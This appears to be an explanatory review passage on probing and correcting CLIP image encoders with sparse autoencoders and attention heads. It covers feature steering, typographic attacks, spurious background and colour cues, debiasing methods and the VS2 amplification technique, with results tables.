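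These scores may be a poor guide to zero-shot labels. Kulkarni and colleagues also steered UnCLIP, a system that generates images from CLIP embeddings. Across the 1,329 concepts that the two SAEs shared, steerability in LLaVA and in UnCLIP had a correlation of only 0.06. The two systems use different CLIP models and layers, which may explain some of the low correlation. When the researchers chose which features to keep by steerability alone, CLIP's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy with the rebuilt activations fell from 74.07% to 70.99%. When they chose by interpretability alone, it fell only to 73.39%. Some of the information CLIP uses for labeling is evidently in features that don't steer LLaVA well.

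### Other image encoders

The same group repeated the LLaVA test with DINOv2, which learned from images without any text. In that test, 19.82% of the features were above average on both scores. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering a vision-language system to remove or replace an object works more reliably with DINOv2 than with CLIP, which keeps less precise information about where things are. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that CLIP's features carry over better than DINOv2's between visual styles, such as photographs and drawings.

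DINOv2 has no text encoder of its own, so none of this tests zero-shot labels. SigLIP-2 would be a better comparison because it matches images with texts as CLIP does, but Teker and colleagues steered only CLIP. In the Stroop test, SigLIP-2 named the ink color correctly on only 5 to 6% of the images where the word and ink disagreed.

### Strengths that never occur naturally

Strengths such as 50 and 150 are probably far above anything an ordinary photograph produces. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained SAEs on the final embeddings of ViT-L/14 and counted activations above 15 as high. The same paper raised a "germany" feature from 0.3 to 20 and then 30 on a photograph of a police vehicle, and a search for similar images then returned a German police vehicle among the closest matches. SAEs differ in scale, so the figure of 15 is only a rough guide to the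 SAE that Joseph and colleagues used.

Strong steering is common in language models too. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found that interesting changes in Claude 3 Sonnet usually required activations outside the range seen in training the SAE. They typically used up to ten times a feature's maximum. At a hundred times the maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as one word fragment repeated endlessly. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that too much strength degraded the output with every SAE method it tested, and that the usable range depends on the method and the model.

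This problem is easier to miss with CLIP. A language model steered too strongly writes gibberish, but CLIP always returns one of the candidate labels, however abnormal its activations are.

We can use the flip threshold to judge whether a given strength is realistic. Suppose a feature never exceeds 10 on real photographs, and each unit of activation moves the margin by 0.001 towards "dragon". Forcing the feature to 150 would move the margin by 0.15, enough to flip almost any label, but at its natural maximum it would move the margin by only 0.01. That could flip the label on many of the CIFAR-100 images with margins below 0.005, but not on an image with a margin of 0.05.

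A feature that flips labels when forced on at realistic strengths may still play no part in the labels CLIP normally gives. For example, CLIP could recognise dragons in ordinary pictures through features for wings, scales and fantasy art, while the "dragon" feature stays inactive on most of them. Forcing the feature on shows that it can change the label. To find out whether CLIP normally uses it, a researcher has to switch it off in pictures that CLIP already labels "dragon" and where the feature is active, then see whether the label changes.

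## Changing the image to set off the wrong feature

Forcing a feature on by hand can put CLIP into a state that no photograph would produce. Changing the image avoids this because the network runs normally. If a feature drives the label "piggy bank", a picture of something else that activates the feature should also get that label.

Adding anything to a photograph activates many features at once, and the person changing it can't choose which ones. A wrong label is therefore good evidence about one feature only if a similar change that leaves that feature inactive doesn't cause the same mistake. An unchanged label is also hard to interpret, because the change may not have activated the feature.

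### Writing on the object

One neuron in CLIP's RN50x4 model, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, fires for pictures of piggy banks and also for the string "$$$". When OpenAI's researchers added dollar signs to a picture of a poodle, CLIP labelled the dog a piggy bank. Dollar signs don't look like a piggy bank or spell the words, so CLIP probably connects the two through a feature that represents money in general, and this neuron is the obvious candidate.

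Most attacks of this kind write the wrong label in the picture. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes two more of OpenAI's examples: an apple that CLIP labelled an iPod because of a handwritten note saying "iPod", and a dog that it labelled a pizza because the word "pizza" was in the picture. Goh and colleagues named these typographic attacks, and in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* they confirmed that the attacks work with both a trained linear classifier and zero-shot labels. The attacks show that CLIP responds to written words, but they are less informative than the dollar signs about which features matter, because a note saying "iPod" could raise the similarity to the text "iPod" through a neuron for the brand, through attention heads that respond to letters, or through many parts together.

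Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, tested later models on photographs of 1,162 scenes, each with an object beside a sticky note bearing an unrelated handwritten word. They also made a copy of each photograph with the word painted over in the note's colour, so the two versions differ only in the writing. The model had to choose between two texts, the object's name and the written word. The table shows six of the 99 models.

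| Model | Training data | Accuracy, blank note | Accuracy, written word |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | OpenAI | 98.2% | 32.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 96.5% | 60.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% |
| ViT-B/16 (SigLIP) | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, filtered by caption | 98.4% | 91.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, but RN50x4, the model with the finance neuron, labelled about two thirds of the photographs with the written word instead of the object. Accuracy fell by an average of 26 points across all 99 models, including some weaker ones that lost nothing. One ViT-B/32 trained on a medium-sized dataset rose from 89.2% to 90.8%, perhaps because it had never learned to recognize written words well.

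The training data made a large difference. Ten ViT-B/16 models that the OpenCLIP project trained on different datasets scored between 68.4% and 91.8% on the attacked photographs. The model trained on an unfiltered collection called CommonPool scored 88.7%, while one trained on only the CommonPool images that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had scored as matching their captions reached 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the filtering passed on the vulnerability. A likely reason is that a model that can read text in images gives high scores to pictures with their captions written on them. The filter then keeps more of these pictures, and the next model learns to read text better.

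Even when writing in a photograph changes its zero-shot label, the encoder's output can still contain enough information for a strong language model to identify the object. The LLaVA systems in this test all use OpenAI's ViT-L/14-336 encoder, which on its own identified the object in only 33.9% of the attacked photographs. The largest LLaVA, with a 34-billion-parameter language model, identified the object 84.9% of the time, and a much smaller one 39.5%. This fits the idea that the writing pushes the output strongly toward the written word but leaves much of the other information in place. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traces that push to particular attention heads in five CLIP models, which engineers can then try to suppress.

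### Objects that share neurons with another class

Gandelsman and colleagues tried to fool CLIP without putting any text in the image. Many neurons are polysemantic, so a neuron that pushes the label towards "deer" may also respond to things unrelated to deer. A picture of a dog surrounded by several of these things should then move towards the label "deer", even though it contains no deer.

The researchers tested this on ViT-B/32 with pairs of classes from CIFAR-10. For each pair, they took the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 that most strongly shift CLIP's choice between the two class names, and used the neurons' text descriptions to decide what else the pictures should contain. They made the pictures with an image generator and removed by hand any that lacked the right object or included the wrong one. CLIP then chose between the two names.

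The researchers compared the results with three other ways of choosing the extra content. One used 100 random neurons. In another, they described the neurons by how ablating them changed CLIP's output, instead of by their second-order effects. The last used no neurons, only the words whose text embeddings lie closest to the difference between the embeddings of the two class texts. The table gives the number of images out of 100 that fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs.

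| Object → wrong label | Second-order effects | Random neurons | Ablation effects | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The random neurons control for the effect of clutter. Filling a picture with unrelated objects hardly ever changed the label, so the choice of neurons mattered. The comparison with similar words controls for objects that go with the wrong class anyway, such as a forest in the case of deer. The difference from similar words is clear for dog and deer and for ship and truck. For bird and frog, the results were 8.0 and 5.0 images, with standard deviations between runs of 4.5 and 2.9, so the difference could be due to chance.

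In four of the five tasks, though, at least 92 of the 100 images failed to fool CLIP. If the label usually depended on a few neurons, and the pictures activated them, many more should have succeeded. They may have failed because each neuron adds too little to the margin. The neuron in the earlier worked example added 0.006. If "dog" beats "deer" by 0.05 on a clear picture of a dog, nine such neurons would have to fire fully to change the label, while the dog itself was activating features for "dog".

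But the low rates don't rule out dependence on a few neurons, because the pictures may not have activated them. The language model that wrote the picture descriptions sometimes left out the chosen words, and the image generator sometimes left out objects. The interactions between neurons mentioned earlier could also have kept some of the chosen ones inactive. The success rates also seem to be out of all 100 images, including those the researchers removed by hand. If they removed half, the success rate among the remaining images would be twice as high.

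The successes are ambiguous too, because an added object activates many neurons besides the chosen 100. In the examples that Gandelsman and colleagues picked out, the added objects contributed most to the wrong label and the real object contributed least. This confirms which parts of the picture led to the wrong label, but not which neurons did. A stricter test would record the activations of the chosen neurons on every generated picture and check whether CLIP made more mistakes when they fired. For the pictures that fooled CLIP, the researchers could then switch those neurons off and see whether the label went back to "dog".

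Written words have a much stronger effect on the same model. Westerhoff and colleagues gave OpenAI's ViT-B/32 photographs containing a handwritten word, also with two candidate labels, and the word changed the model's choice in well over a third of them. The two sets of pictures are very different, so the comparison is only rough. The gap is plausible, though, because the written word names the wrong class directly, while an object that shares a few neurons with that class pushes the model towards it indirectly.

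### Ordinary photographs with the same effect

An unaltered image can also set off the wrong feature. Dreyer and colleagues searched ImageNet for such photographs, using the attribution scores and the three-standard-deviation threshold described earlier. For each class, they took photographs of other things that CLIP's ViT-B/16 rated about as similar to the class text as real members of the class. They then inspected by hand each SAE feature whose score passed the threshold.

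The search found over 220 cases of four kinds. The project's code page, *attributing clip*, gives examples such as "jaguar", which can mean an animal or a car, and "cabbage butterfly". The text embedding of a compound noun like "cabbage butterfly" may lie partly in the direction of cabbages, so an image of a cabbage could score well without any butterfly in it.

To measure how badly each case confuses CLIP, Dreyer and colleagues calculated how well an image's similarity to the class text separates real members of the class from the misleading photographs. They scored this with AUROC, where guessing gives 50%. They started with short class names and then tried two changes, adding templates and using ImageNet's full class names, which often include further names after a comma. The table shows how many points each change added to the score.

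| Kind of failure | Example | Cases | Templates | Full names | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | "crane" (bird or machine) | 76 | +2.0 | +13.5 | +15.1 |
| Compound nouns | "Egyptian cat" | 78 | −0.1 | +6.0 | +5.5 |
| Writing in the image | logos | 21 | +6.3 | +6.8 | +11.7 |
| Misleading backgrounds | water for "beaver" | 57 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The standard errors are about two to four points for the first three kinds and one point for backgrounds. Full names clearly help with ambiguous words. The feature for construction cranes correctly fires on a photograph of a construction crane, but the text embedding of the bird class's name, "crane", points partly towards machines, so the feature supports the wrong class. A fuller name turns the embedding towards birds, and the feature stops supporting that class.

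Fuller names don't help with backgrounds. CLIP learned from captioned images, so if photographs of beavers usually include water, the text embedding for "beaver" will probably point towards water however someone phrases it. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt reduces the effect of a short word written in the image, but this is hard to check with only 21 cases.

They also compared zero-shot labels with linear classifiers that they trained on CLIP's image embeddings. The trained classifiers did much better on ambiguous words and on writing. These classifiers don't use the class name, so its second meaning can't affect their labels. They did worse on misleading backgrounds, because a classifier trained on labelled photographs will use water to recognise beavers if water helps on the training set. Larger CLIP models separated real members of a class from misleading photographs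 better than smaller ones.

These cases are weaker evidence of dependence than they may appear. The search selected photographs with high similarity to the wrong class text, but CLIP may still label some of them correctly because the right class can score even higher. Dreyer and colleagues also didn't switch off the flagged features in these photographs to see whether the confusion went away. An unusually large contribution from one feature suggests that it causes the confusion, but the other features in the photograph may be enough to cause it without that feature.

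### Red skin and missed melanomas

The same group did change the images in a case study on melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, though they tested a trained classifier rather than zero-shot labels. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on image embeddings from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for photographs of skin lesions. The training data had 3,629 melanomas and 4,000 other lesions.

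Two of the SAE features that contributed most to the answer "not melanoma" responded to red or pink in the background. On average, they supplied 4.9% and 2.8% of the classifier's output. To test whether the colour mattered, the researchers doubled the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, so the classifier missed about twice as many. Accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, as expected if the classifier treats red as a sign that a lesion is harmless.

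This is a more direct test than the search through ImageNet, because the researchers named the suspected cue first and then changed it. But doubling the red also recolours the lesion and probably affects many other features, so the two red features may account for only part of the 20-point drop.

To reduce the classifier's reliance on red, Dreyer and colleagues first found the direction in the embedding that corresponds to it. They averaged the embeddings of harmless lesions that strongly activated one of the red features, then subtracted the average for harmless lesions that barely activated it. They then retrained the classifier on embeddings shifted by random amounts along this direction, up to a quarter of its length either way. The random shifts made the amount of red in the embedding a less reliable guide to the answer.

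With the new classifier, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. Larger random shifts made it even more robust. Both red features contributed less than before, and one of them now counted slightly towards melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues note that this could be medically correct if the feature picks up redness in the lesion itself, since some melanomas are red or pink.

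Only the classifier's weights changed, not the encoder's. Zero-shot classification has no such weights to retrain, so to stop a label from relying on redness, an engineer would have to find a better class text or change the activations inside the image encoder.

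## Switching features off to correct wrong labels

Joseph and colleagues tried to correct CLIP's labels by switching off SAE features in ViT-B/32. They used three tasks, each with a cue that should not affect the label:

- CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. CLIP chooses between "male" and "female", and the unwanted cue is blond hair.
- Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs whose makers pasted each bird onto a new background. CLIP chooses between "waterbird" and "landbird", and the unwanted cue is whether the background shows water or land.
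- In typographic attacks, the unwanted cue is a word written in the picture.

The main measure for the first two is worst-group accuracy. The researchers divide the images into four groups by label and cue, such as waterbirds on land, and report CLIP's accuracy on the group where it does worst. CLIP labelled 68.81% of all the Waterbirds images correctly but only 22.43% of the worst group, which is almost certainly waterbirds on land.

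### Choosing what to switch off

The method has four steps:

1. Split the training images into those with the cue and those without it.
2. For each SAE feature in a layer, compare its average activation on the two sets. Select the feature if its average is higher on the images with the cue by more than a threshold τ.
3. Set the selected features to zero while CLIP labels a separate set of validation images.
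4. Repeat with values of τ from 0.000001 to 1 and keep the best one for that layer.

Suppose a feature averages 0.9 on photographs of blond people and 0.2 on the others. The method selects it at τ = 0.5 but not at τ = 1. If F is the set of selected features, switching them off changes an activation z to

z′ = z − Σ_{j in F} f_j(z) n_j

This assumes that the SAE's reconstruction error stays in place, which seems likely because switching off random features usually left accuracy exactly the same. That would not happen if an imperfect reconstruction had replaced z.

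Joseph and colleagues chose τ by two rules. Under the strict rule, they sought the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under the relaxed rule, they prioritized the worst group and accepted a loss of up to 4% in the other groups.

The selection can also pick up features other than the cue. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so features for lipstick or long hair will also be more active on the blond photographs. Switching those off would help blond men get the right label, but it would do so by lowering CLIP's "female" score for everyone. Balancing the two sets by gender before comparing them would avoid this.

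### Blond hair and water

The table gives worst-group accuracy after each kind of change, taking the best result across layers. "Neurons" here are coordinates of the residual stream, which Joseph and colleagues selected by the same steps.

| Switched off | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.78% | 77.78% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
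| Selected SAE features | 81.11% | 86.67% | 24.61% | 36.60% |
| Selected neurons | 78.89% | 80.56% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| Random SAE features | 77.78% | 78.89% | 22.43% | 22.59% |

The selected SAE features did better than both controls, neurons and random SAE features. The comparison with neurons is slightly biased towards the SAEs, because on CelebA the SAE result was the best of 58 combinations of layer and SAE, while the neuron result was the best of only 12 layers. The result for random SAE features was also the best of 58 combinations, yet they gained almost nothing, so luck in picking the best result doesn't explain the gains. But random features are again a weak control, because few of them are active on any given image.

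The gains are small in absolute numbers. The CelebA percentages fit a test set of four groups with 180 photographs each. If so, the strict rule corrected six photographs in the worst group and made no net change in the other three, while the relaxed rule corrected 16 and lost two elsewhere, a net gain of 14. The Waterbirds percentages fit a worst group of 642 images, so the strict rule corrected 14 of them and the relaxed rule 91, but more than 400 stayed wrong.

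### Why the background is harder to remove

Joseph and colleagues suggest that the best layer depends on how spread out the cue is. Land and water fill most of the picture, so their features may be easiest to separate in early layers, before the network mixes them with other information. Blond hair takes up a small area, so later layers may represent it more cleanly.

The results partly fit. With the standard SAEs and the relaxed rule, Waterbirds accuracy peaked at 36.60% in layer 5, then fell steadily to 22.27% in layer 10. In CelebA, the best layers were 7 and 8 under the strict rule and 9 under the relaxed one. But under the strict rule, layers 7 and 8 each got only one more photograph right than layer 11, and layer 3 reached 83.33% under the relaxed rule.

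The fall after layer 5 may also occur because the background reaches the label mostly through the late attention layers. Removing water from the patch tokens before those layers leaves less of it to copy into the class token. If water is removed later, some of it has already been copied.

The background was harder to remove than hair at every layer, probably in part because more photographs needed correcting. CLIP already labelled 78% of the worst CelebA group correctly, but it mislabelled more than three quarters of the worst Waterbirds group, probably often by a wide margin. The background also activates features for waves, reeds, trees and sky, and any that stay on can still support the wrong label. The split by cue is a problem here too, because most waterbirds in the training set appear over water. Features for webbed feet may therefore pass the threshold along with features for water,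 and switching off the webbed-feet features hurts the group that needs help.

Some of the mistakes don't come from the background. *SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) used a segmentation model to remove the background from each Waterbirds image. With the larger ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 45.3% on the full images and 56.5% on the bird alone, so CLIP still mislabelled more than 40% of the worst group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 71.6% when the researchers kept the background but adjusted its pixels until it was equally similar to both class texts. One possible reason is that a bird on an empty canvas is an unusual input for CLIP.

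### Switching off attention heads

A researcher can also remove a cue by switching off whole attention heads. In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues used their text descriptions of heads to pick out by hand those that specialise in locations. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the image embedding with its average over many images, so no later layer could compensate.

Switching off heads chosen for their role raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.7% to 72.9% in ViT-L/14, from 45.6% to 57.5% in ViT-B/16, and from 37.2% to 43.3% in ViT-H/14. The control was the best result from five trials, each with ten random heads switched off. In ViT-L/14 the control reached 57.7%, so switching off heads without regard to their role could give ten of the 25 points gained. In ViT-H/14 the control was no better than plain CLIP.

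These gains are hard to compare directly with the SAE's, which look much smaller, because the starting points differ. The SAE's relaxed gain of 14 points in ViT-B/32 is slightly more than the head method's 12 points in ViT-B/16. The choice of class texts also matters a lot. Wu and Cai's plain ViT-B/32 scored 41.5% on the worst group, nearly twice Joseph and colleagues' baseline.

In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) found the heads without reading descriptions, by measuring how much each head adds to the margin on images whose background contradicts the bird. They suspected the heads that mattered more when CLIP was wrong than when it was right, and replaced those heads' outputs with averages. For heads with the opposite pattern, they strengthened the output along text directions that separate the two kinds of bird.

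They also found that the suspect heads mostly did not encode the background itself. Switching off the heads that CLIP uses to recognise backgrounds sharply reduced its accuracy at naming them, while switching off the suspect heads reduced it much less. The suspect heads seem to encode the link between a background and a kind of bird. If so, removing every location head removes more than necessary, and a method that selects features by how strongly they respond to water could miss the ones that turn "water" into "waterbird".

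### Removing a direction from the embedding

A third approach leaves the encoder alone and edits its output. Someone writes texts that describe the cue, such as "a water background" and "a land background", and takes the difference of their embeddings, scaled to length one, as the direction v. Removing that direction from an image embedding gives

x′ = x − (x·v) v

Before rescaling, removing v from the image embedding x subtracts (x·v) × v·(t_a − t_b), the cue's contribution along v, from the margin between classes a and b. For example, a photo of a duck on a lawn might have a margin of −0.010 for "waterbird" over "landbird". If x·v is −0.10 and v·(t_a − t_b) is 0.15, the background contributed −0.015. Removing it raises the margin to 0.005, and the label becomes "waterbird". Removing v from the class texts instead has the same effect on the margin, unless the texts are rescaled afterwards.

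Yeo and colleagues compared these approaches on Waterbirds. Roboshot edits the image embeddings and also strengthens directions that help tell the classes apart. Ortho-Cali edits the class texts and also makes texts that differ only in the cue more alike. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Location heads off (Gandelsman and colleagues) | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
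| Roboshot | 57.5% | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1% | 73.3% | 18.1% |
| Suspect heads off, class heads strengthened (Yeo and colleagues) | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| The same, added to a trained classifier | 86.4% | 89.6% | 89.1% |

Yeo and colleagues' method performs best among those that need no training, and its results vary least across model sizes. It both switches off the suspect heads and strengthens the class heads, and in their tests the strengthening helped more. The method needs some images with known labels and backgrounds. When the researchers had CLIP guess the backgrounds instead, ViT-B/16's accuracy fell to 61.8%, while the two larger models did about as well as before.

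Ortho-Cali's collapse in ViT-H/14 shows the risk of defining a cue by text, because a direction that separates two phrases may not be the one along which photographs of water and land differ.

The gains mostly disappear when there are more than two classes. On CounterAnimal, which tests many kinds of animal on harder backgrounds, Yeo and colleagues' method improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The other three methods lowered it in every model, by up to 6.1 points. With many classes, a direction or head that misleads CLIP about one pair of animals can be useful for another pair.

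Training gives the best results on Waterbirds, but ordinary training can make the problem worse. In *Cross-Modality Debiasing*, Pang, Hoang and Zhou (2024) trained a small adapter on CLIP's embeddings to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Accuracy was 95.3% on average but only 44.2% in the worst group. Their alternative trains the adapter without labels for individual images. It makes each embedding equally similar to the texts for "male" and "female" while keeping it close to the original. This improved worst-group accuracy over plain CLIP.

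### Words in the picture

For typographic attacks, Joseph and colleagues compared feature activations on ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, with and without a word added to the images. They selected features from the last layer using a threshold of τ = 1, then added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a selected one. Switching off the resulting 495 of 49,152 features lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

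Switching features off was tested on three collections of attacked photographs that had not been used for tuning. The comparison method, Defense-Prefix, learns an extra token that goes before the class name in the text, so it changes the text embeddings and leaves the image encoder unchanged.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 495 SAE features off | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
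| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The two defences work about equally well. PAINT has only 110 photographs, so the SAE's lead of 0.01 there amounts to about one photograph. Joseph and colleagues report no random-feature control for this task, but the gain of 0.25 on Disentangling is too large to come from removing a random 1% of the dictionary.

The 495 features are only 1% of the dictionary, but they could span most of the layer's 768 dimensions. Many of them will be inactive on a typical image, and the number that matter for a single wrong label could be much smaller, but the paper doesn't report it. The widening step also makes the set looser, because two directions with a cosine of 0.2 share only 4% of their squared length, though that is still well above chance in 768 dimensions. The result shows that CLIP's sensitivity to writing is separable enough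 to remove easily, but it is weaker evidence that any one label depends on a handful of features.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, did the same with attention heads. They ranked heads by how much of the class token's attention to the image falls on patches that contain text. Going down the list, they switched off each head whose removal improved accuracy on attacked images, and stopped before accuracy on clean images fell by a full point. In ViT-B, they switched off eight of the 144 heads. Accuracy rose by 12.0 points on RTA-100, 14.6 on PAINT and 31.1 on Disentangling. Each head can write in up to 64 dimensions, so the eight together could cover about 500, which is close to the 495 above.

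The researchers also varied the heads' attention gradually instead of switching them off. The less attention the heads gave to the image, the less often the written word determined the label, which is good evidence that these heads carry information about the word to the label. In WhyLesion-CLIP, adding a misleading word lowered accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the text heads raised it to 81.4%.

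### Which defence leads now

Liu and colleagues reported the best results of this kind in November 2026. They trained a sparse network that keeps each head's features separate, then used two scores to choose heads. The first identifies heads whose features respond to images that have little in common, as a feature for writing does. The second measures how much a head's features depend on the patches where the researchers had added text. In the chosen heads, they moved all of the class token's attention away from the image patches. The table shows results averaged over five CLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14.

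| Method | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 81.5% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 45.6% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Hufe and colleagues | 81.3% | 66.1% | 70.9% | 63.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, first score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 70.9% | 82.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, second score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 71.6% | 75.8% |

The lead doesn't hold for every model. In ViT-L/14, Defense-Prefix was better on Disentangling and Hufe and colleagues' method was better on PAINT. Liu and colleagues left out the SAE method because they had no code for it, but they note that its reported accuracy is close to Defense-Prefix's. As a control, they also switched off 20 random sets of heads of the same size in each model. On average, this changed accuracy on attacked images by between −5.1 and +7.9 points and lowered it on clean images by 3.9 to 11.6 points.

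The sparse network may not be necessary for the defence. When Liu and colleagues ranked heads directly by how strongly added text affected them, without using sparse features, the ranking matched the heads' true effects about as well. The sparse features were useful mainly for the first score, which needs no images with added text.

Blurring the text in an image is a much simpler defence and may work as well as any of these. Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each image and blurred whatever it found. On ImageNet-100 with added words, blurring was more accurate than their own method in all five models (79.6% against 68.8% in ViT-G), and it changed accuracy on clean images by at most 0.3 points. The detector has to run on every image, whereas switching off heads adds no computation after the initial search. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with blurring, so it is unclear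 which is better.

Switching off the text heads also removes an ability that some users want. On a test of reading words in photographs, Hufe and colleagues' ViT-B fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. Liu and colleagues expect a similar loss from their method but have not measured it. They reduced the smaller loss of accuracy on ordinary labels by switching off a head only when its output on an image is unusually large compared with its output on text-free images. With the first score, this cut the average loss on clean images from 1.0 point to 0.2, but accuracy on the three attack collections was two to six points lower than when the heads were always switched off.

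## Amplifying features to raise accuracy without labels

An engineer can switch off an unwanted cue only if they know what it is. Amplifying whatever features are already active on an image doesn't require that knowledge, and it may raise the right class's score above the others. *Visual Sparse Steering (VS2)* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with SAE features and raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on all nine datasets tested, provided the SAE was trained on images from the same dataset. This is weak evidence that CLIP's labels depend on sparse features, because a short calculation shows that almost any set of features would give much the same result.

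### How the method works

Chatzoudis and colleagues trained a top-k SAE on the class token after the encoder's last layer, using unlabelled images. For ViT-B/32, the SAE has 3,072 features, at most 64 of them active on an image. Call the class token x. For each test image, the method has five steps:

1. Encode x with the SAE to get the active features.
2. Multiply all their activations by a factor γ, such as 1.5.
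3. Decode both the original and the amplified activations, and take the difference v between the two results.
4. Add λv to the original token, where λ sets the strength.
5. Rescale the new token to the length of the old one.

Taking a difference in step 3 preserves the original token, including whatever the SAE did not reconstruct. The table compares VS2 with two simpler methods that replace the token with the SAE's reconstruction, one with the features at their normal strength and one with them amplified. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes, and CUB-200 covers 200 bird species.

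| Images | Encoder | Plain CLIP | Reconstruction | Amplified reconstruction | VS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/32 | 61.1% | 58.2% | 62.7% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 64.0% | 63.4% | 66.8% | 68.1% |
| CUB-200 | ViT-B/32 | 51.8% | 48.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% |
| CUB-200 | ViT-B/16 | 55.1% | 51.4% | 53.3% | 56.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 56.6% | 36.3% | 39.5% | 58.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 58.8% | 62.9% |

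VS2 raised accuracy by 3.45 and 4.12 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.9 to 1.9 points on the other two datasets. With the larger ViT-L/14, the gains were 0.9 to 1.8 points. Steering more layers lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/16, steering the last two layers gave 65.7%, and steering the last three gave 59.4%, below plain CLIP.

### Why the dictionary drops out

The SAE's reconstruction of x is

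x̂ = f_1 n_1 + f_2 n_2 + … + b

where f_j is the activation of feature j, n_j is its direction and b is the constant offset. Amplifying multiplies every f_j by γ but leaves b alone, so the offsets cancel in the difference:

v = (γ − 1)(f_1 n_1 + f_2 n_2 + …) = (γ − 1)(x̂ − b)

The reconstruction x̂ equals x minus the reconstruction error ε. Substituting this, and writing α for λ(γ − 1), gives the new token before rescaling:

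x′ = x + α(x − b) − αε

The settings γ and λ affect the result only through α. For example, γ = 1.5 with λ = 2.1 gives exactly the same result as γ = 2 with λ = 1.05. When Chatzoudis and colleagues tried many combinations, the good ones lay along a diagonal band, as we would expect if only α matters.

If the SAE rebuilds the token perfectly, ε is zero and the features drop out of the formula, leaving only a push away from b. Any other dictionary that rebuilt the token equally well, with the same offset, would move it by the same amount. Training tends to leave b close to the average activation, because a constant can represent what all the images share without using any features. Chatzoudis and colleagues also describe VS2 as steering away from the average.

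With a real SAE, the dictionary still has some effect through the error. The new token can also be written as

x′ = b + (1 + α)(x̂ − b) + ε

VS2 therefore scales up the part of the token that the SAE can rebuild and leaves the rest at its original size. This could raise accuracy if the rest is mostly noise, but lower it if the rest contains the details that separate two similar classes.

### What moving away from the average does to a label

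Leave out layer normalisation and the final scaling, let x and b now stand for the two vectors after the projection P, and let Δ be the difference t_a − t_b between two class texts. With a perfect SAE, the margin after steering is

(1 + α) x·Δ − α b·Δ

Suppose CLIP labels a photograph of a tractor "lawn mower", with a margin for "tractor" over "lawn mower" of x·Δ = −0.01, and the average image in the collection leans further towards "lawn mower", with b·Δ = −0.04. With α = 0.5, the photograph's new margin is 1.5 × (−0.01) + 0.5 × 0.04 = +0.005, so its label becomes "tractor".

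These margins are made up, but on CIFAR-100 CLIP's most common wrong label for tractors was "lawn mower", and VS2 raised accuracy on tractors from 55% to 80%. Accuracy on "man" rose from 53% to 74%, mostly because VS2 corrected images mislabeled "boy". Chatzoudis and colleagues take this as a sign that VS2 amplifies the evidence in each image that distinguishes its class from similar ones. The formula gives a simpler explanation. The term −α b·Δ is the same for every image, so if CLIP leans towards "lawn mower" on the whole collection, removing part of that lean will help it label many tractors correctly.

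Removing the lean would also mislabel a photograph of a real lawn mower if it had the same margins as the tractor. Removing it is still usually worthwhile on a benchmark where every class is equally common, because a general lean towards one class is then mostly a mistake. If most of the photographs showed lawn mowers, the lean would be useful.

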